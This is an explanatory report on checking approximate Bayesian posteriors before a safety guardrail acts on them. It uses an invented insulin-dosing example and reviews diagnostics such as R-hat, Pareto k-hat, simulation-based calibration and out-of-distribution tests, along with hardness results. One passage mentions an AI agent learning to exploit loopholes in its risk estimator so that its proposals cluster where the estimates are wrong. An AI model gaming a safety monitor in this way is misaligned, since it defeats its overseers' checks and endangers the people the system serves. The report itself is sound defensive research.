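# Abstaining or falling back to a safe default when posterior inference looks unreliable

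## Why an approximate posterior needs a check before anyone acts on it

An AI system that acts in the world can estimate, before each action, how likely that action is to cause harm, and hold back when the estimate is too high. It can get this estimate by Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability, and updates those probabilities on data to get the posterior. For most realistic models nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so an inference algorithm returns an approximate posterior, usually with no certified limit on its error. The system can guard against this error by checking the approximate posterior at run time. If the check fails, the system rejects the approximate posterior and uses a fallback, such as doing nothing, repeating the inference more slowly, switching to a simple controller with its own safety argument,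 or asking a person.

### Where the posterior enters

The arrangement matters most to proposals for AI systems that carry numerical safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named these proposals "guaranteed safe AI" and described three components they share. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative assurance, at best a proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Developers can build the AI system itself in any way, including as an opaque neural network, but the assurance can be no more reliable than the world model.

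The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this kind of work with £59m. In May 2026 it updated the thesis of its *Safeguarded AI* programme to focus on verification tools and cybersecurity, and it has dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical uses, in which software controls physical equipment.

The running example is a program that proposes insulin doses for a person with diabetes. All of its numbers are invented. Too much insulin drives blood sugar dangerously low, so the safety specification limits the probability of a reading below 3 millimoles per litre in the next four hours to at most 1%. The world model is a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code with two extra instructions, one that draws a value at random and one that conditions on an observation. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this format promising for world models.

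*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) illustrates conditioning with a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel. Someone throws a fair die until a 6 comes up, and every throw turns out even. The expected number of throws is 1.5. It would be 3 if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6, but with all six faces, long runs seldom stay even. A run of *n* throws that stays even and ends at its first 6 has probability (1/3)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/6, and these probabilities sum to 1/4. Dividing by 1/4, as Bayes' rule requires, gives (2/3)(1/3)ⁿ⁻¹, a distribution with mean 1.5. The sum is a simple geometric series here, but it becomes the troublesome step in a realistic model, where it runs over every combination of parameter values.

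The insulin program draws the person's insulin sensitivity and speed of digestion from a prior, simulates blood sugar, and conditions on two weeks of sensor readings. Each proposed dose is then a query to the world model, asking for the harm probability, the probability that this dose violates the specification. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, set out the general form. Write τ for a hypothesis (they say "theory"), *D* for the data, *x* for the proposed action in its context, *H* = 1 for harm, and *q* for the approximate posterior. Then

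$$P(H=1 \mid x, D) \;\approx\; \sum_{\tau} q(\tau \mid D)\, P(H=1 \mid x, \tau).$$

Suppose the exact posterior gives 90% to "ordinary sensitivity", under which a certain dose has a 0.2% chance of causing a low, and 10% to "high sensitivity", under which the chance is 12%. The harm probability is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.38%, and the dose fails the specification. If the inference algorithm misses the high-sensitivity hypothesis and gives 100% to ordinary sensitivity, the computed harm probability is 0.2% and the dose passes.

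### How the approximations work, and why they come without an error bound

Sampling methods replace the posterior with a collection of draws from it. The crudest version runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the data. This discards three runs in four in the die example, and would discard practically all of them for two weeks of glucose readings. To avoid this, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the space of parameter values in small random steps, following a rule that makes it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. But Zaiser and colleagues note that such methods typically offer no strong guarantee on the error after a finite time.

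Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains of 20,000 steps on a target made of two well-separated clumps of equal weight, starting all four in the same clump. The chains never left it and so missed half the target, yet they passed two standard convergence monitors in all 30 repetitions. The same paper proves that for any finite list of checks, there is a chain that satisfies every item exactly, at every finite time, and still has the wrong distribution. This is because each monitor measures the error along one direction, so a finite set of monitors leaves some directions unmeasured.

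Mathematical analysis can sometimes guarantee convergence when monitoring a chain cannot. *Convergence Bounds for Monte Carlo Markov Chains* (2024) reviews methods for bounding the distance between a chain's distribution and its target at a given time, and notes that the analysis is often hard. In many applications no useful bound exists. According to *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (2010), one may not know whether a chain on 2¹⁰⁰ states needs a thousand steps or 2⁵⁰. That paper also shows, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that deciding whether a chain is close to its target at a given time is computationally intractable in general, even when one knows that it will converge within some much longer (polynomial) time. These worst-case results do not mean that any particular glucose model is intractable, but they rule out an efficient test that would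 certify every model.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimization. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, bell curves for instance, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual objective is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which satisfies

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \log p(D) - \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid D)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* lies from the exact posterior. Raising the ELBO shrinks that distance. But log *p*(*D*) contains the same intractable sum as before, so the final value of the ELBO does not reveal how much distance is left. This objective also tends to favour fitting one clump well over covering several, which in the insulin case could mean losing the sensitive patients.

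In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) called the lack of justified and computationally efficient accuracy measures a major obstacle to variational inference, and derived bounds on the error in posterior means and uncertainties under fairly mild conditions. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) proves tight bounds for two model families, one common in modelling the topics of documents and the other in modelling communities in networks. But a harm probability often depends on the tail of a distribution, and knowing the mean and spread to within some margin may constrain that probability very little.

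Amortized inference does nearly all the work before deployment. Developers simulate many pairs of parameter values and data from the world model and train a neural network to map data straight to an approximate posterior. A new query then takes almost no compute. A guardrail has to answer quickly, and Bengio and colleagues see amortization as a plausible way to make run-time harm estimates computationally feasible. But the training objective, as Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe it in *BayesFlow 2*, is an average over simulated data sets, and the usual calibration test also checks an average. These averages give weak assurance about any single answer, because a network can do well on average and still do badly for one patient. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) warn in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* that the same network may suit some data sets perfectly and be "utterly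 untrustworthy" for others.

Some restricted models are exceptions. Zaiser and colleagues built a tool, Diabolo, that computes lower and upper bounds on the exact posterior. It handles programs whose variables are non-negative whole numbers, but it does not scale to very large programs. It also does not allow continuous distributions, so it cannot handle a model with a continuously varying insulin sensitivity.

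Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale of verifiers, from 0 to 10, that shows how much approximate inference weakens a guaranteed safe design. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit sits at level 6. Strong guarantees start at level 8, which requires a bound that holds after a finite amount of computation. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI allows asymptotic assurances, so a system at level 6 is not excluded, but such an assurance is little help to a person about to receive a dose. A run-time check is meant to provide some protection before inference has converged.

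### Two reasons to decline an action

A system may decline an action because the estimated risk is high, or because the estimate is unreliable, whether high or low. Most work on guardrails addresses the first case. For example, Bengio and colleagues reject an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, and the predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far. This report addresses unreliable estimates.

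Caution about the uncertainty that a posterior expresses does not protect against hypotheses that the algorithm dropped. Bengio and colleagues offer a cautious rule that takes the highest harm probability under any hypothesis with enough posterior weight, instead of averaging over hypotheses. With high probability, the result is at least as large as the true risk, provided the prior gave the true hypothesis some weight and the rule's cut-off is low enough. In the insulin example, the rule would return 12%, rather than the average of 1.38%. But the proof assumes the exact posterior. If the approximate posterior has lost the high-sensitivity hypothesis, the rule returns 0.2%. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems. They also worry that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, in which case its proposals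 would cluster where the estimates are wrong.

Research on language-model agents also suggests that predicting harm does not always prevent it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that constraining an agent's actions by predicted outcomes gave useful protection in some combinations of model and environment, but could also reduce task completion and require substantially more computation. This evidence is indirect, because a language model's forecast is not a posterior computed from an explicit model.

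The distinction also changes what to do next. If a trustworthy estimate puts the risk of a dose at 12%, the program can propose a smaller dose and query the posterior again. If the posterior is suspect, the estimate for the smaller dose is suspect too. Giving no insulin isn't automatically safe either, because untreated high blood sugar is harmful.

### What can make an estimate untrustworthy

Even when the world model is adequate and the query is ordinary, the algorithm may return something other than the posterior, for example because a chain got stuck in one clump or a network was badly trained. Software faults can also cause this. Zaiser and colleagues recount a case in which guaranteed bounds exposed wrong results from Pyro, a widely used inference tool. The sampler apparently relied on an undocumented assumption that every run of a program makes the same number of random draws, which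 is false for programs with random loops.

The query may lie outside what the model covers. If developers trained the network on simulated adults who eat regular meals, a query about someone on the second day of a fast is outside the support of the training simulator, but the network will still return a smooth, confident-looking posterior. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that its own estimator's approximation is valid only over that support.

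The model may also be wrong. If it leaves out the effect of exercise on insulin sensitivity, even an exact posterior would mislead, and better inference would not help. Kühmichel and colleagues note that a converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior implied by the assumed model, however poorly that model represents reality, whereas an amortized network given real data unlike its simulations can return something that corresponds to no coherent Bayesian update. With amortized inference, then, a wrong model can also cause a wrong computation, and the symptoms overlap. It is still worth separating the two causes, because slower inference can fix a faulty computation but would only reproduce a modelling mistake more precisely.

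### The run-time loop

An insulin program proposes four units before dinner, and the system queries the world model about that dose. A fast inference algorithm, probably an amortized network, returns an approximate posterior, which gives a harm probability of, say, 0.4%. Before using that figure, the system computes one or more diagnostics, which are quantities that indicate whether the approximate posterior is reliable. If the diagnostics look acceptable, the system accepts the query, compares 0.4% with the 1% limit, and releases the dose. If the estimate were 3% with the same diagnostics, the system would still accept the query, but it would use the estimate to refuse the dose. If the diagnostics look bad, the system rejects the query, ignores the 0.4%, and goes to its fallback. Rejecting the query and releasing nothing is called abstaining.

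Suppose the program handles 1,000 queries in this way and accepts 900, so its coverage, the share of queries accepted, is 90%. We count an approximate posterior as wrong only if it puts the harm probability on the wrong side of the 1% limit. Suppose 9 of the 900 accepted queries have wrong posteriors. These are missed failures, and they give a selective risk, the error rate among accepted queries, of 1%. Suppose 20 of the 100 rejected queries also have wrong posteriors. The other 80 are false alarms, because their posteriors were good enough. Without the check, 29 of the 1,000 decisions would have been based on a wrong posterior. The check therefore lowers the error rate from 2.9% of all queries to 1% of accepted queries, but it sends 80 people to the fallback needlessly.

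Selective risk can also count harms instead of errors, and the two counts can differ. A dose with a perfectly computed harm probability of 0.8% passes the limit, but about one in 125 such doses will still end in a low.

Of these quantities, only coverage can be measured while the system runs. Counting missed failures and false alarms requires the exact posterior, or something close to it, which the system lacks. Developers can estimate both on simulated patients or by repeating a sample of queries with much slower inference. The first approach depends on how closely the simulations resemble real patients, and the second on how trustworthy the slower method is.

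## Checks on whether the posterior was computed correctly

Without an exact posterior for comparison, a diagnostic has to work from the algorithm's own output. It also takes the world model as given, so it cannot detect errors in that model.

### Comparing chains

Split R-hat is the most common of the well-established diagnostics for MCMC. The analyst runs several chains from different starting points, cuts each chain in half and compares the halves. If *W* is the average variance within a half, *V* the variance of the halves' means, and *N* the number of draws per half, then R-hat is the square root of ((*N* − 1)/*N* × *W* + *V*)/*W*. It is close to 1 when all the halves cover the same region, and analysts commonly distrust values above 1.01. Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so analysts also compute an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate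 a given average equally well. Both diagnostics can miss errors. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which R-hat failed to reveal bias in very long chains on a funnel-shaped posterior, and adds that convergence diagnostics do not reveal the direction or size of a bias.

### Importance weights

Amortized networks and variational fits produce no chains to compare. But if the program can calculate the prior density and the likelihood for any parameter values, the system can check each draw against the formula for the posterior. Draw *s*, with parameter values θₛ, gets the importance weight

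$$w_s = \frac{p(D \mid \theta_s)\, p(\theta_s)}{q(\theta_s \mid D)}.$$

The numerator is the posterior density up to an unknown constant. Equal weights therefore mean that *q* has the right shape wherever it placed draws, and a large weight means that *q* placed too few draws nearby. The system can also use the weights to correct its estimate, by taking a weighted average over the draws instead of a plain one. Computing the weights requires a likelihood that the program can evaluate, and Kühmichel and colleagues note that many simulators can only generate data.

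A common summary of the weights is their effective size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_s w_s\right)^2}{\sum_s w_s^2}.$$

If all 2,000 draws have the same weight, the effective sample size is 2,000. Now suppose one draw has weight 500 and the other 1,999 have weight 1. The weights sum to 2,499 and their squares to 251,999, so the effective sample size is about 25. If the heavy draw comes from the high-sensitivity hypothesis, which gives the dose a 12% chance of causing a low, and the other draws give it a 0.2% chance, the weighted probability of harm is 2.6%. Without the heavy draw it would be 0.2%, so that one draw determines whether the dose meets the 1% limit.

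If that draw had not come up, the effective size would also have looked excellent. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning by Chatterjee and Diaconis against judging importance sampling by its own estimate of the variance. The paper's alternative, Pareto k-hat, estimates how heavy the tail of the weight distribution is from the largest weights. With *S* draws, the method takes the largest 0.2*S* or 3√*S* weights, whichever is fewer (134 weights when *S* is 2,000), and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them. The chance of a weight above *w* eventually falls off like *w* to the power −1/*k*, so a larger *k* means a heavier tail. The variance is finite if *k* is below 0.5, and at 1 or above even the mean is infinite. The method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted distribution, which makes the weighted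 estimate more stable.

Vehtari and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the number of draws that a reliable estimate needs, 10 to the power 1/(1 − *k*). That is 100 draws at *k* = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. Turning the rule around gives the largest acceptable k-hat for a given number of draws, and they cap it at 0.7:

$$\hat{k} < \min\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} S},\; 0.7\right).$$

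The limit on k-hat is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 from about 2,000 upwards. It is capped at 0.7 because above that value bias dominates the error however many draws there are, and the usual standard error becomes unreliable. The same limit appears in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026), and Li and colleagues accept reweighted draws from an amortized network when k-hat is at most 0.7.

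K-hat can detect failures that the standard theoretical conditions miss. Vehtari and colleagues used 10,000 draws from a heavier-tailed distribution to approximate a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions. The importance weights were bounded and had finite variance in every case, which in theory guarantees convergence. Yet by 128 dimensions, all but a few draws had weights of practically zero, and k-hat detected the failure.

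But the limit is too lenient for estimating a harm probability. Vehtari and colleagues approximate the effective sample size as *S* divided by 10 to the power *k*/(1 − *k*), and they call this approximation optimistic. With 2,000 draws and k-hat right at the limit, it gives about 10. Ten effective draws may be enough for a rough posterior mean, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether a probability is above or below 1%. A guardrail would need a stricter limit, such as *k* = 0.5, where the same approximation gives 200.

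### Too few draws for a rare harm

Even exact draws can give a poor estimate of a rare event. Suppose the insulin program takes *S* independent draws from the exact posterior, simulates four hours of blood sugar for each, and counts the runs that end in a low. If the true harm probability is *p*, the standard error of the estimate relative to *p* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pS}}.$$

For *p* = 1% and 2,000 draws, the relative error is 22%. With that many draws, a dose with a true harm probability of 1.2% would get an estimate at or below 1% about one time in four. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 9,900 draws, or about a million if the harm probability is one in 10,000. The effective size of 25 in the weighting example would give a relative error of about 200%. The formula applies when each simulated outcome is either harm or no harm. If the program can calculate the chance of harm directly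 for each draw of the parameters, averaging those chances gives a less noisy estimate.

The system can allow for this noise by comparing an upper confidence limit, rather than the estimate itself, with the 1% threshold. If none of 2,000 independent exact draws is harmful, the harm probability could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The dose passes because this limit is well below 1%. A dose passes this stricter test only if at most 12 of the 2,000 draws are harmful, an estimate of 0.6%, so many doses with true harm probabilities between 0.6% and 1% will fail. More draws would shrink this group, which makes noise an easier problem than bias. However, the confidence limit is valid only if the draws come from the posterior.

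### Why good parameter estimates do not guarantee a good harm estimate

Analysts usually run diagnostics on the model's parameters, such as insulin sensitivity, but a harm probability may depend on a small region of the parameter space that hardly affects those diagnostics. Suppose the exact posterior for sensitivity is a standard normal distribution, and the dose causes low blood sugar whenever sensitivity exceeds a value that leaves 1.5% of the distribution above it. An approximate posterior with the right mean but a standard deviation 10% too small puts only 0.8% above that value, so the dose passes.

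The importance weights would show little sign of a problem here. With 2,000 draws, the effective sample size would be about 1,940, and the tail index *k* of the weight distribution is 0.19, far below the limit. Using the weights in the average would largely correct the harm estimate, but a system that computed them only as a check and then used the original draws would release the dose. Well-behaved weights are therefore better evidence that the reweighted estimate is accurate than that the original one is.

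One remedy is to run the diagnostics on the harm estimate itself. Vehtari and colleagues use a version of k-hat computed from each weight multiplied by the quantity of interest, *h*. This helps when *h* can grow very large, but a harm indicator is only ever 0 or 1. For quantities that can be zero, an earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) multiplies the weight by √(1 + *h*²) instead. For a harm indicator this factor is either 1 or 1.41, which leaves the tail index unchanged, so the result gives almost no information specific to harm. R-hat and effective sample size also fail if no draw is harmful, because the indicator is then zero throughout and both formulas divide zero by zero.

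### Simulation-based calibration

Developers can test an amortized network before deployment with simulation-based calibration (SBC). They draw a patient's parameters from the prior, simulate two weeks of glucose readings, and run the network on them. They then record where the patient's true insulin sensitivity ranks among the network's draws. If the network returns exact posteriors, the true value is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks over many simulated patients form a flat histogram. A pile-up at both ends means the posteriors are too narrow, and a pile-up at one end means they are biased.

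This works because the data and the true parameters come from the same joint distribution that defines the posterior. Given the simulated readings, the true parameters are a draw from the exact posterior, indistinguishable from any other draw. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) gives a related identity, that the exact posterior averaged over simulated data sets equals the prior. It also explains why one simulation proves little. In its example, faulty code returns a posterior with the right centre but ten times the right width, and an analyst looking at a single case might conclude that the code worked.

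*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, says that simulation-based calibration (SBC) usually requires 1,000 to 10,000 simulations. This takes a lot of computation with MCMC, which needs a new run for every data set, but a trained network can process them all in seconds. A more serious problem is that SBC averages over all simulated patients. Suppose developers sort 1,000 ranks into 20 bins. Each bin should hold about 50 ranks, give or take about 7 by chance, so the histogram will look normal even if the network fails badly for 5 of the 1,000 patients. Errors in opposite directions for different groups of patients can also cancel out.

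Whether SBC detects an error also depends on which quantity is ranked. A network that always returned the prior, whatever the readings, would pass an SBC test on the parameters because the true values are drawn from the prior. Säilynoja and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ranking the likelihood of the data instead can reveal this fault.

### Checking one data set

Säilynoja and colleagues adapted SBC to a single observed data set and call the method posterior SBC. In the insulin program, the system would draw parameters from the approximate posterior for the actual patient and simulate another two weeks of readings from them. It would then run the inference again on the real and simulated readings together and rank the original draw among the new posterior draws. Repeating this many times should again give a flat histogram of ranks, because the posterior after the real readings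 acts as the prior for the simulated ones. According to *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), this kind of check is often more relevant than ordinary SBC once real data have arrived.

Säilynoja and colleagues tested posterior simulation-based calibration (SBC) on a model of 50 groups with five observations each, in which the group averages vary around a common mean. When the spread between groups is small, the group averages are forced close together and the posterior narrows like a funnel. A sampler that moves well through the wide part may fail to explore the narrow part. The model can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways, each of which produces a funnel for some data sets but not others. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulations detected no problem with either version. Posterior SBC, conditioned on particular data sets, revealed clear bias in whichever version had the funnel.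 Standard MCMC warnings also appeared in these cases, but posterior SBC added the direction and size of the bias.

Amortized inference benefits more from posterior SBC because it lacks those warnings. Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models that combine people's decisions with measurements of their brain activity. Both passed ordinary SBC, but posterior SBC on two real data sets found miscalibration in each. It was minor for one model and appeared on only one data set. For the other model, one parameter was severely miscalibrated on both data sets.

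How long posterior SBC takes depends on the inference method. For a predator–prey model fitted by MCMC to historical counts of hare and lynx pelts, the initial fit took 10 seconds, but 500 rounds of the check took 2.5 hours, which is too slow when a dose must be chosen before dinner. With an amortized network the check takes seconds, although Li and colleagues note that developers must train the network on data sets of twice the normal length. Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the posterior.

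The local classifier two-sample test, which Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023) introduced in *L-C2ST*, avoids rerunning the inference. Developers simulate many pairs of parameters and data. For each simulated data set, they also take a draw from the network's approximate posterior. They then train a classifier to tell the true parameters from the network's draws, given the data. For parameters θ and data *x*, the best possible classifier would give the probability that θ is the true value as

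$$d(\theta, x) = \frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{p(\theta \mid x) + q(\theta \mid x)}.$$

The classifier's output is one half wherever the approximate and exact posteriors agree. At run time, the system draws parameters from the approximate posterior for the current patient, feeds them to the classifier, and averages the squared distance of its outputs from one half.

Linhart and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier and unlimited draws, this average is zero if and only if the approximate posterior is exact. They write that these assumptions are "never met in practice". A real classifier produces some deviation even when the posterior is correct, so the test needs a threshold. Developers set it by retraining the classifier many times on data with shuffled labels and recording how large the deviations get by chance. They do this before deployment, so a query needs only draws and classifier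 evaluations. For normalizing flows, a common type of network, they can reuse the retrained classifiers for new posterior estimators. A pass means that this classifier found no difference larger than chance. Li and colleagues warn that the test's power can depend heavily on the classifier's design and on how much simulated data it gets. Their default first check is a test for unusual inputs, which needs less computation.

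### A failure that passes every check

Suppose a patient's readings have two possible explanations. Ordinary sensitivity has 98% of the posterior mass, and the proposed dose would be harmless under it. An unusual combination of very high sensitivity and slow digestion has the other 2%, and under it the dose would cause low blood sugar with probability 0.9. The true harm probability is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, above the 1% limit. The inference algorithm samples the ordinary explanation perfectly but never samples the unusual one. The dose is harmless in all 2,000 draws, so the algorithm reports a harm probability of 0.

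The 95% upper limit on the harm probability is 0.0015, a twelfth of the true value, because the draws do not come from the posterior. Bad luck in sampling does not explain the error, since the chance that 2,000 independent exact draws would all miss a mode (a clump of probability) containing 2% of the posterior mass is less than one in a hundred thousand trillion.

If the algorithm is MCMC and every chain starts in the main mode, the chains agree and R-hat is close to 1. The importance weights are all equal, because the approximate posterior has exactly the right shape within the main mode. Their effective sample size is therefore 2,000, and k-hat is low because they have no heavy tail. A real network would probably give the small mode some tiny probability, say one in a million. A draw from that mode would have a weight about 20,000 times the others, enough to trigger a warning, but the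 chance of getting one in 2,000 draws is only 0.2%. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy tail can look light in constructed cases, but report that, except with very few draws, they have not seen this in any of their simulations or applications.

An algorithm that always leaves out the same region also passes posterior SBC, because it performs exact inference for a different model, one whose prior excludes that region. The parameters that start each round come from the main mode, so the simulated readings also reflect ordinary sensitivity. The updated posterior then stays in the main mode, and the ranks are perfectly uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that biased inference would remain consistent in this way as more data come in.

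The local classifier test has a similar weakness because it evaluates the classifier only at draws from the approximate posterior. In the main mode, the approximate density is 1/0.98 times the exact one, so a perfect classifier returns 0.495 instead of 0.5. The average squared deviation is about 0.000025, which is nonzero, as the theorem requires, but too small to distinguish from the chance deviations of a real classifier. The perfect classifier would return 1 in the missing mode, but no draws land there.

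Ordinary SBC starts from parameters in every region, so it has some chance of detecting the problem. Suppose one simulated patient in ten has a small second mode containing 2% of the posterior probability, and the network always misses it. The true parameters then fall in a missed mode in only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of simulations, too few to distort the histogram.

The predator–prey model has a small second mode, which explains the pelt counts as mostly noise. Some randomly started chains got stuck there, so Säilynoja and colleagues used a quick approximation to start the chains in the main mode. Posterior SBC then indicated good calibration. Starting in the main mode makes sense for learning about hares and lynxes, since the second mode has very little mass, but it would be risky if a harm probability depended mainly on the second mode.

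Li and colleagues note that the usual training objective for amortized networks favours covering all modes, so a poorly trained network tends to spread its posterior too widely, which importance weights can often correct in low or moderate dimensions. But the objective averages over data sets, so it barely changes if the network drops a mode that holds 2% of the posterior probability and appears for only one patient in a thousand.

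### What the hardness results rule out

Under standard assumptions, no efficient diagnostic can be right about every Markov chain, though a better one might catch more failures. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel prove this even for a deliberately easy version of the task. They measure error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The diagnostic is given the rule that generates the chain, its starting state, a time *t*, and a correct upper bound, *t*_max, on the chain's mixing time, which is the time after which the distributions from any two starting states differ by at most 1/4. It must output "converged" if the chain comes within 1/4 − δ of its target before time *t*, and "not converged" if the chain is still more than 1/4 + δ away at a later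 time *ct*. Either output is acceptable for chains in between.

They prove that this task is SZK-hard for every δ from 0 up to, but not including, 1/4, provided that

$$c < \frac{t_{\max}}{4t}\, \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1+4\delta}\right).$$

SZK (statistical zero knowledge) is a class of problems, some of which researchers believe have no polynomial-time solution. A polynomial-time diagnostic would solve every problem in the class. If *t*_max is 1,000 times *t* and δ is 0.1, the result holds for *c* up to 89, so it is hard in general even to tell a chain that converges by time *t* from one that is still far from its target at 89*t*.

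The proof builds a chain from two programs that each generate random strings. The chain's state is a string and a dial with *m* positions. At each step, the first program replaces the string if the dial is at 1, the second replaces it if the dial is at 2, and otherwise the string stays the same. The dial then moves to a random position. In the long run, each program supplies half of the strings. A chain that starts with the dial at 1 gets its first string from the first program. If both programs produce the same distribution, the chain has converged after that step. If their outputs never overlap, the chain is still half the maximum distance from its target, and each later step only multiplies that distance by (*m* − 2)/*m*. Diagnosing convergence therefore means deciding whether two arbitrary programs produce nearly the same distribution, which is one of the hardest problems in SZK.

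The task gets harder if the diagnostic must vouch for every starting state. It is then coNP-hard, at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, for

$$c < \frac{3/4-\delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{t_{\max}}{t^2 n^3}},$$

where *n* is the number of bits in a state. The proof uses a chain that flips random bits of a string but tends to stay put at any string that solves the formula. If there is no solution, the chain converges quickly from everywhere. If there is one, a chain that starts on it stays there for a long time. This matters less to a system that knows where its chains start, because a chain starting elsewhere would almost never meet the solution, and the solution has almost no probability in the target distribution anyway.

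With no bound on the mixing time and *t* allowed to be exponentially large, the task is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel note that this version excludes many practical situations.

These theorems cover only the worst case, so a diagnostic could still catch most failures in practice. They also do not apply directly to amortized networks or variational fits, which are not Markov chains.

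Even a perfect solution to their task would not catch the missed mode. A chain that covers only the main mode is at distance 0.02 from its target, far below 1/4, so the correct answer is "converged". A guardrail with a 1% harm limit needs a much finer test. Such a test would be no easier to build, because it would also have to distinguish a nearly perfect chain from one that misses half its target, and the SZK result covers that case.

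## Detecting queries the model has no basis to answer

An inference algorithm can pass every check on its computation and still give a useless answer when the query lies outside what the world model covers. This can happen to the insulin program in three ways. The network may receive readings unlike those in its training simulations, such as the fasting patient's. The query may concern a dose under conditions to which the model assigns almost no probability, such as a marathon after two days without food. Or no hypothesis in the model may describe the person's body, as when the model leaves out exercise.

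Slower inference can help with the fasting patient if the model's equations also hold during a fast, but it cannot correct a model that leaves out the effect of exercise. When a query assumes conditions that are almost impossible under the model, the probability of harm may be undefined, or so sensitive to small errors that more computation barely helps.

### Inputs unlike the simulations

The first check that Li and colleagues recommend for amortized inference measures how far a new data set lies from the simulated ones. Two weeks of glucose readings are too long to compare directly, so a function *s* condenses them into a few numbers, or summary statistics. Developers can pick these by hand (the average reading and the spread, say) or use the ones that the network learned in training. With μ and Σ as the mean and covariance matrix of the summaries over the training data sets, the Mahalanobis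 distance of a data set *y* is

$$D_M(y) = \sqrt{(s(y)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (s(y)-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. Suppose the average and the spread have a correlation of 0.8 among simulated patients. A patient 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of 1.6. A patient 1.5 above on the average and 1.5 below on the spread has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual on its own.

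To set the threshold, developers compute the distance for every training data set. The system then flags a new data set if

$$D_M(y) > \text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\big(D_M(y^{(1)}), \ldots, D_M(y^{(M)})\big).$$

The default α is 0.05, so the test flags about one in twenty data sets that come from the simulator. If the two summaries in the example follow a bell curve, the threshold is about 2.4, and only the second patient exceeds it. Li and colleagues suggest that α can be fairly high, because in their workflow a flagged data set goes on to further steps. But α sets only the rate of false alarms on simulated data, and how many foreign data sets the test misses depends on how they differ from the simulations.

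Li and colleagues also warn that a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a better posterior. The test only detects data sets outside an ellipsoid around the training summaries. If the simulated patients form two clusters, one with low average readings and one with high, a patient midway between them has a distance near zero and passes, even though no simulated patient is similar to that patient.

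Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, compare whole distributions of summaries instead. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel κ, a function that is large when two points are close together. For summaries *z*, *z*′ of simulated data and *w*, *w*′ of observed data, it is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,w)].$$

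With a suitable kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is zero only if they are the same. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the network's training objective that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution, which gives the test a known distribution to compare against. To set the threshold, they repeatedly simulate as many data sets as they have observed and record how large the MMD gets by chance.

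A guardrail usually has data from only one patient. In that case, their estimator and kernel make the first two terms constant, so the score depends only on how close the patient's summaries are to the simulated ones on average. With a narrow enough kernel, the score would flag the patient between the two clusters.

Schmitt and colleagues tested the method in five experiments. In the simplest, a network condensed 100 observations to either two or four summaries and inferred two means from them. Both versions detected a wrong prior, but only the four-summary version detected a wrong spread or contaminating noise. Two numbers are enough to infer two means and need not carry any information about spread. The two-summary version still estimated the means fairly well in the cases it missed, while the four-summary version made larger errors, so Schmitt and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off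 between detecting faults and withstanding them. Missing a wrong spread is more serious for a guardrail, because a harm probability depends on the tail of a distribution.

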